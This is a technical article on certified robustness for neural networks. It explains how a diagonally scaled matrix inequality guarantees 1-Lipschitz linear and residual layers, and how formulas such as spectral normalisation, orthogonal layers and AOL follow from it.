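# Certifying Lipschitz bounds for neural network layers with matrix inequalities and diagonal scaling

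## Lipschitz constants, margins and matrix inequalities

A Lipschitz bound for a neural network is a proven limit on how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Such bounds matter especially for classifiers, which give an input such as an image one score per class and choose the class with the highest score. If the scores can change only slowly as the image changes, and the highest score is well above the others, no small change to the image can alter the chosen class. Over the past decade, researchers have learned to build Lipschitz bounds into networks layer by layer. Several of their methods reduce to a single matrix inequality, in which a diagonal matrix scales a layer's weights.

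Ordinary training does not produce this property. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They found a nearly invisible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Images changed in this way are usually called adversarial examples. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable, while much smaller optimised changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

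Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke many of them, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts. Even if one attack fails, another might succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including untested ones.

### How far a function can stretch a distance

Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector v. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

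‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function with a constant of at most 1 never increases a distance and is called 1-Lipschitz. The activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, has constant 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of the S-shaped sigmoid is exactly 1/4, where earlier work had given 1. Both values are safe to use in a proof, since any number above the true constant is still a valid bound, but the larger value gives a weaker guarantee. A number below the true constant would make the guarantee invalid.

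The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer f(x) = Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. The bias b has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. For example, if W has rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it maps (1, 1), of length √2, to (2, 1, 1), of length √6, stretching it by a factor of √3. It maps (1, −1) to (0, 1, −1), leaving its length unchanged. These two factors, √3 and 1, are the singular values of W, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is √3, or about 1.73.

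A network is a chain of layers, and constants multiply along a chain. If g has constant L₁ and f has constant L₂, then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(y))‖ ≤ L₂‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − y‖.

Repeating the step for every layer gives the product bound, which limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network to at most the product of its layers' constants. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's constant is also at most 1, regardless of depth. This is why designers work with 1-Lipschitz layers and can check each layer separately.

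The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds can grow quickly. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, ranging from 2.75 to 11, which multiply to about 793,000. They noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough bound rules them out. The product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most.

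Unlike composition, addition can raise the Lipschitz constant above 1 even when both functions are 1-Lipschitz. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives L₁ + L₂ as the bound for the sum of two functions with Lipschitz bounds L₁ and L₂. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, so even with a 1-Lipschitz correction this rule gives a bound of 2, and ten such layers in a row get a bound of 1,024. Proving that a residual layer is 1-Lipschitz therefore requires analyzing how the correction and the input interact.

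### From a gap in scores to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores for an input x, before any final softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities without changing their order). Let y be the class with the highest score, and let F be L-Lipschitz. If an adversary adds a perturbation δ to the input, the score vector moves by a distance s ≤ L‖δ‖.

The most damaging move of length s lowers the winner by s/√2 and raises one rival by s/√2. Its length is √((s/√2)² + (s/√2)²) = s, and it shrinks the gap between the two classes by 2s/√2 = √2·s. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that no other move of the same length does more. For every rival class j, then,

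F_y(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − √2·L·‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive, and the answer stays the same, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

This is the certified radius, and Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the result in this form. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the radius is the gap divided by √2. A cruder argument, which allows the top score to fall by s and a competing score to rise by s at once, gives a radius of only half the gap.

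Suppose the task is to certify a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length could change one colour value by 36 of the usual 255 steps, nine values by 12 steps each, or 1,296 values by one step each. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the gap between the top two scores has to exceed √2 × 36/255, which is about 0.20. Scores of 0.62 and 0.40 have a gap of 0.22 and give a certified radius of about 0.156, which is enough. Scores of 0.55 and 0.40 give a radius of only about 0.106, so the network gets no certificate at 36/255. The method is conservative and can fail to certify an answer that no perturbation of that size would change.

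A gap is informative only alongside the Lipschitz constant, since multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both by ten. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, gave the right class a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34. With the product bound of 793,000 for AlexNet, a gap of 10 would certify a radius of less than 0.00001.

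Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version for networks whose last layer is linear. If w_y and w_j are the rows of that layer's weight matrix for two classes, and the layers before it have Lipschitz constant L′, the gap between the two scores can shrink at a rate of at most L′‖w_y − w_j‖. This bound equals √2·L′ when the rows are orthonormal. Similar rows give a smaller bound and therefore a larger radius.

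Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer, so its radius holds only with high probability. *RRISE* (2026) reports that this takes up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. Solver-based verification can give a deterministic answer for an already trained network, but it has to search around each input separately, and exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A Lipschitz certificate, by contrast, needs one run of the network and a subtraction.

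### Stable answers and correct answers

The certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, a large certified radius means that it also labels every image within that radius a dog. A network that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly stable even though it has learned nothing.

For this reason researchers report certified accuracy at a stated radius, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Suppose a network classifies three of four test images correctly, with certified radii of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and misclassifies the fourth, with a radius of 0.50. Its ordinary accuracy is 75%. Its certified accuracy at 36/255, or about 0.14, is 50%, because the third image's radius is too small and the fourth image is misclassified. Brau and colleagues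 point out that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust at that radius, since the network may also be robust to perturbations that the proof does not cover.

### Comparing matrices

The remaining task is to guarantee that each layer is 1-Lipschitz, which is convenient to express using an ordering of symmetric matrices. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For symmetric matrices A and B, A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite.

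The matrix W from the earlier example shows what this has to do with stretching. The squared length of Wv is vᵀWᵀWv, and here WᵀW has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Subtract it from 3I, where I is the identity matrix. The result has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and

vᵀ(3I − WᵀW)v = v₁² − 2v₁v₂ + v₂² = (v₁ − v₂)²,

which is never negative. So WᵀW ⪯ 3I, which says exactly that ‖Wv‖² ≤ 3‖v‖² for every v, or that W stretches nothing by more than √3. With 2I in place of 3I the claim fails, because v = (1, 1) gives −2. In general, a matrix W has spectral norm at most L precisely when WᵀW ⪯ L²I.

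The order does not compare matrices entry by entry. For example, WᵀW ⪯ 3I even though the off-diagonal entries are 1 in WᵀW and 0 in 3I. Some pairs are not comparable, such as diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), neither of which lies below the other.

We can replace 3I with a diagonal matrix T = diag(t₁, t₂) whose entries can differ. For this W, the condition WᵀW ⪯ T holds exactly when t₁ and t₂ are both at least 2 and (t₁ − 2)(t₂ − 2) is at least 1. This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which has the form A ⪯ B with the unknowns entering the matrices linearly. The matrix T − WᵀW contains t₁ and t₂ only to the first power, and their product appears only when the condition is written out as scalar inequalities. Therefore, if two choices of T satisfy the condition, any weighted average of them does too.

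Minimising a linear function of the unknowns under such conditions is a semidefinite program (SDP). Minimising t₁ + t₂ in the example gives t₁ = t₂ = 3, the multiple of the identity found above. Minimising t₁ + 4t₂ instead gives t₁ = 4 and t₂ = 2.5. The set of permitted values is convex, so a solver can search for the best value overall without getting stuck at a local one. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole trained network this way. Solvers become too slow for large networks, so Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, look for formulas that satisfy an LMI without a solver.

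Diagonal matrices suit that purpose because they are easy to compute with. A diagonal matrix acts on each coordinate separately, and you can invert it or take its square root by doing the same to each diagonal entry. Multiplying W on the right by T^(-1/2) divides each column of W by the square root of the corresponding diagonal entry of T.

Diagonal dominance also gives a quick test for whether a given T is large enough. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and every such matrix is positive semidefinite. The matrix 3I − WᵀW passes, since 1 ≥ 1 in both rows. But the test can reject a valid T. With t₁ = 4 and t₂ = 2.5, T − WᵀW has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 0.5), which is positive semidefinite but fails the test in its second row, since 0.5 < 1.

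### Activation functions

Matrix inequalities deal with linear maps and quadratic expressions, and an activation function is neither. The way around this is to keep only one fact about it. An activation σ is slope-restricted on [0, 1] if the straight line between any two points of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues list ReLU, tanh and sigmoid as examples. If the input to σ changes by p and its output by q, the restriction amounts to

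q² ≤ pq.

For ReLU, moving the input from −1 to 2 gives p = 3 and q = 2, so q² ≤ pq becomes 4 ≤ 6. This inequality is quadratic, so it can be included in a matrix inequality. Each neuron has one such inequality, and adding them with non-negative weights gives another valid inequality. Anything that follows from this sum holds for every activation that satisfies the restriction.

Slope restriction is a stronger condition than being 1-Lipschitz. The absolute value function is 1-Lipschitz, but it has slope −1 for negative inputs, so it is not slope-restricted. GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs within small groups, is also 1-Lipschitz but not slope-restricted. Araujo and colleagues note that their result for residual layers therefore excludes GroupSort, while their linear layers work with any 1-Lipschitz activation.

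### Free weights under a fixed limit

Training does not automatically preserve any of these conditions. Each small step changes the weights to reduce the errors on the training data, and a matrix with spectral norm 1 before a step will usually have a different norm after it. Adding a penalty can pull the weights back towards the permitted set. In practice this keeps them near the set but does not guarantee that they are in it, as a proof requires.

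Brau and colleagues describe the more common alternative, called parameterization. Training adjusts a matrix θ without any restriction, and the layer applies the weights Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed map whose output always keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz. The simplest such map divides θ by its spectral norm. Training computes Φ(θ) each time the network processes data and has to differentiate through it, so Φ must be fast to compute. Φ should also shrink the weights no more than necessary, since even a layer whose weights are all zero is 1-Lipschitz. The condition WᵀW ⪯ T, with T diagonal, turns the choice of Φ into a search for good formulas for T.

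## How one matrix inequality certifies a linear and a residual layer

Let W be a matrix with m rows and n columns w₁, …, wₙ, and let T be an invertible diagonal matrix with entries t₁, …, tₙ. Theorem 1 of Araujo and colleagues states that if WᵀW ⪯ T, then both of these layers are 1-Lipschitz:

g(x) = WT^(-1/2)x + b

h(x) = x − 2WT^(-1)σ(Wᵀx + b)

The linear layer turns n numbers into m. The residual layer h has n neurons, and its input x and output both have m numbers. Neuron i computes σ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ), where σ is the activation, and the layer subtracts 2/tᵢ times this value from x in the direction wᵢ. The Lipschitz bound for h requires σ to be slope-restricted on [0, 1].

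The condition makes every diagonal entry of T positive, so T has an inverse square root. The i-th diagonal entry of T − WᵀW is tᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖², which cannot be negative because the matrix is positive semidefinite. So tᵢ ≥ ‖wᵢ‖² ≥ 0, and tᵢ is nonzero because T is invertible.

### The linear layer

For two inputs x and y, the bias cancels and

‖g(x) − g(y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀT^(-1/2)WᵀWT^(-1/2)(x − y)

≤ (x − y)ᵀT^(-1/2)TT^(-1/2)(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

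Applying WᵀW ⪯ T to the vector T^(-1/2)(x − y) gives ‖WT^(-1/2)(x − y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. For the earlier matrix W with rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and T = diag(4, 2.5), the scaling divides the first column of W by 2 and the second by √2.5. The resulting matrix has squared singular values 1 and 0.3, so the scaled layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, compared with √3 for the unscaled layer.

### The residual layer

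Now take two inputs x and y of the residual layer and let d = x − y. Let the vectors p = Wᵀd and q hold the changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs, respectively. Slope restriction means that qᵢ² ≤ pᵢqᵢ for every neuron i. Fazlyab and colleagues allow any interval of slopes [α, β], for which the inequality becomes (qᵢ − αpᵢ)(qᵢ − βpᵢ) ≤ 0. They call such a condition an incremental quadratic constraint because it relates changes in the activation's input to changes in its output, whatever the starting values.

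Dividing the i-th neuron's constraint by tᵢ and adding them all up gives

qᵀT^(-1)q ≤ pᵀT^(-1)q.

The next step is to expand the squared distance between the two outputs:

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = ‖d − 2WT^(-1)q‖²

= ‖d‖² − 4dᵀWT^(-1)q + 4qᵀT^(-1)WᵀWT^(-1)q.

Since dᵀW = pᵀ, the middle term is −4pᵀT^(-1)q, which is at most −4qᵀT^(-1)q by the summed constraint. Applying WᵀW ⪯ T to the vector T^(-1)q shows that the last term is at most 4qᵀT^(-1)q. The two bounds cancel and leave ‖d‖², so h is 1-Lipschitz.

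The same W and T show where a residual layer reduces the distance between inputs. Let σ be ReLU with zero bias. For the input (3, 1, 2), the two neurons receive 4 and 5. Dividing by the entries of T gives 1 and 2, and W maps (1, 2) back to (3, 1, 2). The layer subtracts twice this vector, so h(3, 1, 2) = (−3, −1, −2). The layer maps 0 to 0, so the distance between these two inputs does not change.

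For x = (1, 0, 0) and y = (−1, 0, 0), the squared distance falls from 4 to 1.38. The activation accounts for 2.6 of this decrease, because each neuron's input changes by 2 while its output changes by only 1, so pᵢqᵢ exceeds qᵢ². The remaining 0.02 comes from the gap between WᵀW and T.

The cancellation also explains the factor 2 in the layer. If we replace it with some positive number c, the two bounds become −2c and c² times qᵀT^(-1)q, and their sum is at most zero only when c ≤ 2. An activation with smaller slopes allows a larger factor. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so four times the sigmoid still satisfies the slope constraint, and a sigmoid layer can use a factor of 8 instead of 2.

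This reasoning comes from control theory, where engineers often study a Lur'e system, in which a linear system is connected in a feedback loop to a fixed nonlinear component. The name goes back to 1944 work by Lur'e and Postnikov on the stability of control systems. Araujo and colleagues point out that a residual layer has this form. The weights Wᵀ produce a signal, the activation transforms it, and the result feeds into the next state, which here is the layer's output. Control engineers describe the nonlinear component only by quadratic inequalities it satisfies, then look for a matrix inequality that guarantees stability for every component that satisfies them. They typically solve these matrix inequalities numerically. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) credits the incremental quadratic constraint to Megretski and Rantzer, who published on the method in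 1997.

### Why the weighting must be diagonal

The proof gives each neuron's constraint its own positive weight, 1/tᵢ. It is tempting to use more general weightings, since all the neurons apply the same function. Fazlyab and colleagues did so in their original lemma, which for a pair of neurons also allowed the inequality

(qᵢ − qⱼ)² ≤ (pᵢ − pⱼ)(qᵢ − qⱼ).

This is false, though it resembles slope restriction applied between two neurons. Slope restriction compares two values of σ, while qᵢ − qⱼ is the difference between two changes and involves four values of σ.

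*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with ReLU. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1, so the inputs change by 1.5 and 1 and the outputs by 0 and 1. The left side of the inequality is then 1 and the right side is −0.5.

The error can produce a false certificate. Pauli and colleagues built a tanh network with two hidden neurons that closely follows the cosine function between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount and p₁ = p₂. The false inequality then forces q₁ = q₂. Since the network's output is the difference between the two neurons plus a constant, this would mean the output never changes. The matrix inequality therefore allows an arbitrarily small Lipschitz bound for a function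 that does vary. LipSDP is the semidefinite program that Fazlyab and colleagues built on this lemma. Later statements of it, including the one in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), require diagonal, non-negative multipliers.

For the linear layer, the proof works with any positive definite T, diagonal or not. The residual layer is different. Let W have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and choose T = WᵀW, which satisfies the inequality with equality but is not diagonal. With ReLU and zero bias, wherever the first neuron is active and the second is not, the layer becomes

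h(x₁, x₂) = (−x₁, 2x₁ + x₂).

Moving the input by (1, 0) within that region moves the output by (−1, 2), so the layer stretches this step by a factor of √5, or about 2.24.

### The correction as a gradient step

A second explanation of the residual layer does not start from matrix inequalities at all. A function σ with slopes between 0 and 1 never decreases, so it is the derivative of a convex function φ. For ReLU, φ(s) is s²/2 when s is positive and 0 otherwise. Define

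V(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ)/tᵢ.

V is convex, and its gradient is WT^(-1)σ(Wᵀx + b). The residual layer h(x) = x − 2∇V(x) is therefore one step of gradient descent on V with step size 2.

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, arrived at layers of this kind by treating a residual network as a series of small steps along a continuous path. Suppose two points move downhill on V, each with velocity −∇V at its current position. The squared distance between them changes at the rate

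−2(∇V(x) − ∇V(y))ᵀ(x − y).

For a convex V this is never positive, so the points never move apart. But a network has to take finite steps, which can overshoot. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) illustrate this in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* with V(x) = ‖x‖²/2, whose gradient is x. A step of size s maps x to (1 − s)x. The continuous movement always shrinks distances, but the step expands them when s exceeds 2.

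How long a step may be depends on how fast the gradient changes. If ∇V is L-Lipschitz and V is convex, the Baillon–Haddad theorem gives

(∇V(x) − ∇V(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≥ (1/L)‖∇V(x) − ∇V(y)‖².

Expanding the squared distance after a step of size s and inserting this bound gives

‖x − y − s(∇V(x) − ∇V(y))‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² + (s² − 2s/L)‖∇V(x) − ∇V(y)‖².

The bracket is at most zero whenever 0 ≤ s ≤ 2/L, so steps of up to 2/L do not expand distances.

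The inequality WᵀW ⪯ T guarantees L ≤ 1, which permits the step size of 2. If p and q again denote the changes in the neurons, the left side of the Baillon–Haddad inequality is pᵀT^(-1)q. The summed constraint makes this at least qᵀT^(-1)q, and WᵀW ⪯ T makes qᵀT^(-1)q at least ‖WT^(-1)q‖², the squared change in the gradient. The algebraic proof uses the same two inequalities, so both arguments certify exactly the same layers.

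Meunier and colleagues use a single step size for all neurons, determined by the spectral norm of W, whereas a diagonal T allows a different step size for each neuron. They also considered an implicit step, which evaluates the gradient at the point where the step ends. This requires only convexity and puts no limit on the step size, but each step involves solving an equation. They found the training time prohibitive, and their preliminary results were not competitive.

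### One neuron

The smallest example has one input, one neuron with weight W = 2, no bias and ReLU. Here WᵀW = 4, so the condition is T ≥ 4. For negative x the neuron is off and h(x) = x. For positive x,

h(x) = x − 2 · 2 · (1/T) · 2x = (1 − 8/T)x.

With T = 4, the slope for positive inputs is −1, and the layer is h(x) = −|x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. With T = 3, the slope is −5/3, so the layer stretches distances between positive inputs by a factor of about 1.67. Any T above 4 keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz but weakens the correction. At T = 8 the layer maps every positive input to zero, and at T = 16 it halves them. The linear layer g(x) = 2x/√T also needs T ≥ 4 to be 1-Lipschitz, since its slope is 1 at T = 4 and about 1.15 at T = 3.

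In higher dimensions, a residual layer with a single ReLU neuron, weight vector w, no bias and T = ‖w‖² leaves x unchanged when wᵀx is negative and reflects it in the hyperplane perpendicular to w when wᵀx is positive. Meunier and colleagues note that this is the Householder activation, which other researchers had introduced separately. With w = (1, −1) and T = 2, the layer swaps the two coordinates whenever the first is larger, which sorts them in ascending order. This is the MaxMin activation, or GroupSort with groups of two, so Theorem 1 proves that MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz.

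### GroupSort after a layer and inside one

GroupSort can follow a linear layer because the proof for g does not involve an activation. In the residual layer, σ is part of the correction, and the proof depends on the inequality qᵢ² ≤ pᵢqᵢ, which sorting can violate. For example, when the input changes from (2, 1) to (3, 0), the output of MaxMin changes from (1, 2) to (0, 3). The first input rises by 1 while the first output falls by 1, so the inequality would require 1 ≤ −1.

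The layer itself can then expand distances. Suppose W and T are both the 2 × 2 identity, which satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T, and the activation is MaxMin with no bias. The layer maps (2, 1) to (0, −3) and (3, 0) to (3, −6), so the distance between the points triples from √2 to 3√2. This happens because MaxMin can reverse the direction of a change in its input, which the gradient of a convex function never does.

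Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, describe GroupSort with different quadratic inequalities, which use the facts that sorting is 1-Lipschitz and keeps the sum of each group unchanged. They also tried writing MaxMin as a residual network with two ReLU neurons and applying slope restriction to each. The best bound they could get that way was √2, although the true constant is 1 and the single-neuron form above gives exactly 1. A certificate of this kind can therefore depend on how one writes the same function.

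### When the inequality is also necessary

By Theorem 1, WᵀW ⪯ T is sufficient for a layer to be 1-Lipschitz, and for the linear layer g it is also necessary. If g is 1-Lipschitz, then ‖WT^(-1/2)v‖² ≤ ‖v‖² for every v. Substituting v = T^(1/2)u gives uᵀWᵀWu ≤ uᵀTu for every u, which is WᵀW ⪯ T. So if a positive diagonal T violates the inequality, the linear layer increases the distance between some pair of inputs.

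For the residual layer with ReLU, it depends on whether all the neurons can be active at once. Suppose some input makes every wᵢᵀx + bᵢ positive. Near that input ReLU changes nothing, and apart from a constant the layer is multiplication by

I − 2WT^(-1)Wᵀ.

This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are 1 − 2μ, where μ ranges over the eigenvalues of WT^(-1)Wᵀ. Since μ is never negative, 1 − 2μ lies between −1 and 1 exactly when μ ≤ 1. The nonzero eigenvalues of WT^(-1)Wᵀ are the squares of the nonzero singular values of WT^(-1/2), so requiring every μ ≤ 1 is again the condition WᵀW ⪯ T.

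Such an input exists whenever the columns of W are linearly independent, because Wᵀx can then take any value. It also exists whenever all the biases are positive, since x = 0 then activates every neuron. If no such input exists, the inequality can be stricter than necessary. For example, a layer with a scalar input, two ReLU neurons with weights 1 and −1, no bias, and T = tI has at most one active neuron at a time. It reduces to h(x) = (1 − 2/t)x, which is 1-Lipschitz for every t ≥ 1, but WᵀW ⪯ tI requires t ≥ 2. At t = 1 the inequality fails, although the layer is h(x) = −x, which preserves every distance.

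That exception depends on the biases. If both biases are 1 instead of 0, both neurons are active for x between −1 and 1, where the slope is 1 − 4/t, so t must be at least 2. In general, large enough biases make all the neurons active at any chosen input. So for ReLU, h is 1-Lipschitz for every possible bias exactly when WᵀW ⪯ T. This certificate is useful during training because the biases can change freely without being checked.

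A tanh layer without biases needs the inequality because of its behavior near x = 0, where tanh has slope 1. For a sigmoid layer, the weaker inequality WᵀW ⪯ 4T is enough. In the one-neuron example, a sigmoid layer is safe at T = 3 and even at T = 1.

### Columns of zeros

If a column of W contains only zeros, the matching neuron has no effect on the residual layer, and any positive tᵢ satisfies the theorem. However, some formulas compute tᵢ from row i of WᵀW, which is all zeros in this case. They then give tᵢ = 0, so T has no inverse.

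Araujo and colleagues avoid the inverse by working with a diagonal matrix Γ in place of T^(-1). Their condition is

ΓWᵀWΓ ⪯ Γ,

and the layers become g(x) = WΓ^(1/2)x + b and h(x) = x − 2WΓσ(Wᵀx + b). When Γ is invertible, multiplying the condition by Γ^(-1) on both sides gives WᵀW ⪯ Γ^(-1), which is the original inequality with T = Γ^(-1). But an entry of Γ may also be zero. In the linear layer, a zero entry removes one input coordinate, which cannot increase any distance. In the residual layer, it removes one neuron's correction. Theorem 1 then covers the coordinates or neurons that remain.

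With a single weight W = 2, the new condition is 4γ² ≤ γ, so γ can be anything from 0 to 1/4. At γ = 1/4 the residual layer is −|x| as before, and at γ = 0 it returns its input unchanged. Because the condition allows γ = 0, a program can set the entry of Γ for a zero column to 0 and use the usual formula for the other entries.

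## What each choice of the scaling matrix gives

Theorem 1 leaves the choice of T open, and each formula for T gives two designs, one linear and one residual. Araujo and colleagues showed that four existing methods, which other researchers had derived in quite different ways, follow from such formulas. Their theorem also gave the missing linear or residual counterparts to these methods.

The formulas all start from the matrix A = WᵀW, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j of W. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the columns. As a running example, let W have two columns of length 2 and 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, so that A has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). Then WᵀW ⪯ T holds exactly when t₁ ≥ 4, t₂ ≥ 1 and

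(t₁ − 4)(t₂ − 1) ≥ 1.

The pairs for which this product equals 1 form a curve. On the curve, neither entry of T can decrease unless the other increases. A T beyond the curve is still valid, but it shrinks the weights more than is needed for the guarantee.

### One scale for the whole layer

The simplest choice is T = ‖W‖²I, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The linear layer becomes

g(x) = Wx/‖W‖ + b,

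which is spectral normalisation. In the example ‖W‖² = (5 + √13)/2, or about 4.30, so both entries of T are 4.30. This point lies on the curve.

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilise training, not for certification. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's derivatives, which can be unbounded and which vanish if the discriminator separates the two kinds of image perfectly. Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm limits the discriminator's Lipschitz constant to 1.

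An older technique, weight normalisation, fixes the length of each row of W instead. Miyato and colleagues pointed out that with d rows of length 1, the squared singular values add up to d, so the matrix can stretch a vector by the maximum, √d, only if all but one of its singular values are zero. A discriminator that has to be sensitive therefore tends to rely on a single feature of the image. The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so the others can take any value up to it.

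*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) uses a looser rule, which divides W only if its norm exceeds a chosen bound β. With β = 1, this amounts to T = max(1, ‖W‖²)I. Training on supervised tasks was faster with this rule.

Putting T = ‖W‖²I into the residual layer gives the convex potential layer, CPL:

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²)Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

The convex potential layer (CPL) is the gradient step that Meunier and colleagues derived, with the same step size for every neuron. Araujo and colleagues describe CPL as the residual version of spectral normalisation because both layers use the same scaling matrix T.

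The drawback of a single scale is that the direction the matrix stretches most determines the scaling for all the others. In the example, the normalised matrix has singular values 1 and 0.40. Training sends error signals backwards through the same matrices, and a signal that lay along the weaker direction in each of ten such linear layers would shrink to about 0.0001 of its original size, so the layers near the input would hardly learn.

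### Orthogonal layers

This shrinkage disappears if all the singular values of W equal 1, which means WᵀW = I. Then T = I satisfies the inequality with equality, and the linear layer g(x) = Wx + b preserves every distance. The remaining task is to construct such a W.

Two common constructions start from a free square matrix θ and form K = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Kᵀ = −K. One construction takes the matrix exponential exp(K), which is orthogonal because exp(K)ᵀexp(K) = exp(−K)exp(K) = I. The other is the Cayley transform,

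(I − K/2)^(-1)(I + K/2),

which is also orthogonal because the two factors and their transposes commute and cancel. In two dimensions K contains a single number k. The exponential rotates the plane by an angle of k and the Cayley transform rotates it by 2 arctan(k/2), so k = 1 gives about 57 and 53 degrees.

Meunier and colleagues found that these constructions come from the same continuous movement as CPL. They add a term Kx to the velocity −∇V(x) from the previous section. This term does not change the distance between two points, because dᵀKd = 0 for every difference d. A plain finite step along Kx, however, adds ‖Kd‖² to the squared distance. The distance is preserved by following Kx exactly, which gives the matrix exponential, or by taking a step that uses the average of its start and end points, which gives the Cayley transform.

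Brau and colleagues list another map, θ(θᵀθ)^(-1/2), which a layer called LOT uses. It has the form WT^(-1/2) with W = θ and T = θᵀθ, a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. The linear half of Theorem 1 still applies, because its proof in the previous section needed only a positive definite T. A diagonal T changes only the lengths of the columns of W, but a full T can also change the angles between them. LOT must compute a matrix inverse square root at every training step.

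The residual partner of an orthogonal layer is h(x) = x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b). If W is square, σ is ReLU and b = 0, this simplifies to

h(x) = −W|Wᵀx|,

where the bars take the absolute value of each coordinate. The layer rotates (or reflects) its input, folds it along the coordinate axes, and transforms it back with a change of sign. Within each region where the signs of Wᵀx stay the same, it preserves all distances.

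### Row sums

One could also train a network without restrictions and divide each weight matrix by a bound on its norm afterwards. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, explain why this works badly. It shrinks the range of the network's outputs by the product of all the factors, and the network no longer fits its data. They therefore scale the weights during training and use a bound that needs no iterative computation:

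tᵢ = Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|.

Setting each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW gives a linear layer called the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL). In the example, the row sums are 5 and 2, and (5 − 4)(2 − 1) = 1, so this T also lies on the curve. The scaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.55, compared with 1 and 0.40 for spectral normalisation.

Prach and Lampert prove that the choice is valid with the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². For any vector v,

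vᵀAv ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Aᵢⱼ||vᵢ||vⱼ| ≤ Σᵢⱼ ½|Aᵢⱼ|(vᵢ² + vⱼ²) = Σᵢ tᵢvᵢ² = vᵀTv.

If the columns of W are orthogonal, A is diagonal and both inequalities become equalities for every v. T then contains only the squared column lengths, and scaling makes the columns of W orthonormal. For example, if W has orthogonal columns of lengths 10 and 1, AOL scales both to length 1, while spectral normalisation scales them to lengths 1 and 0.1.

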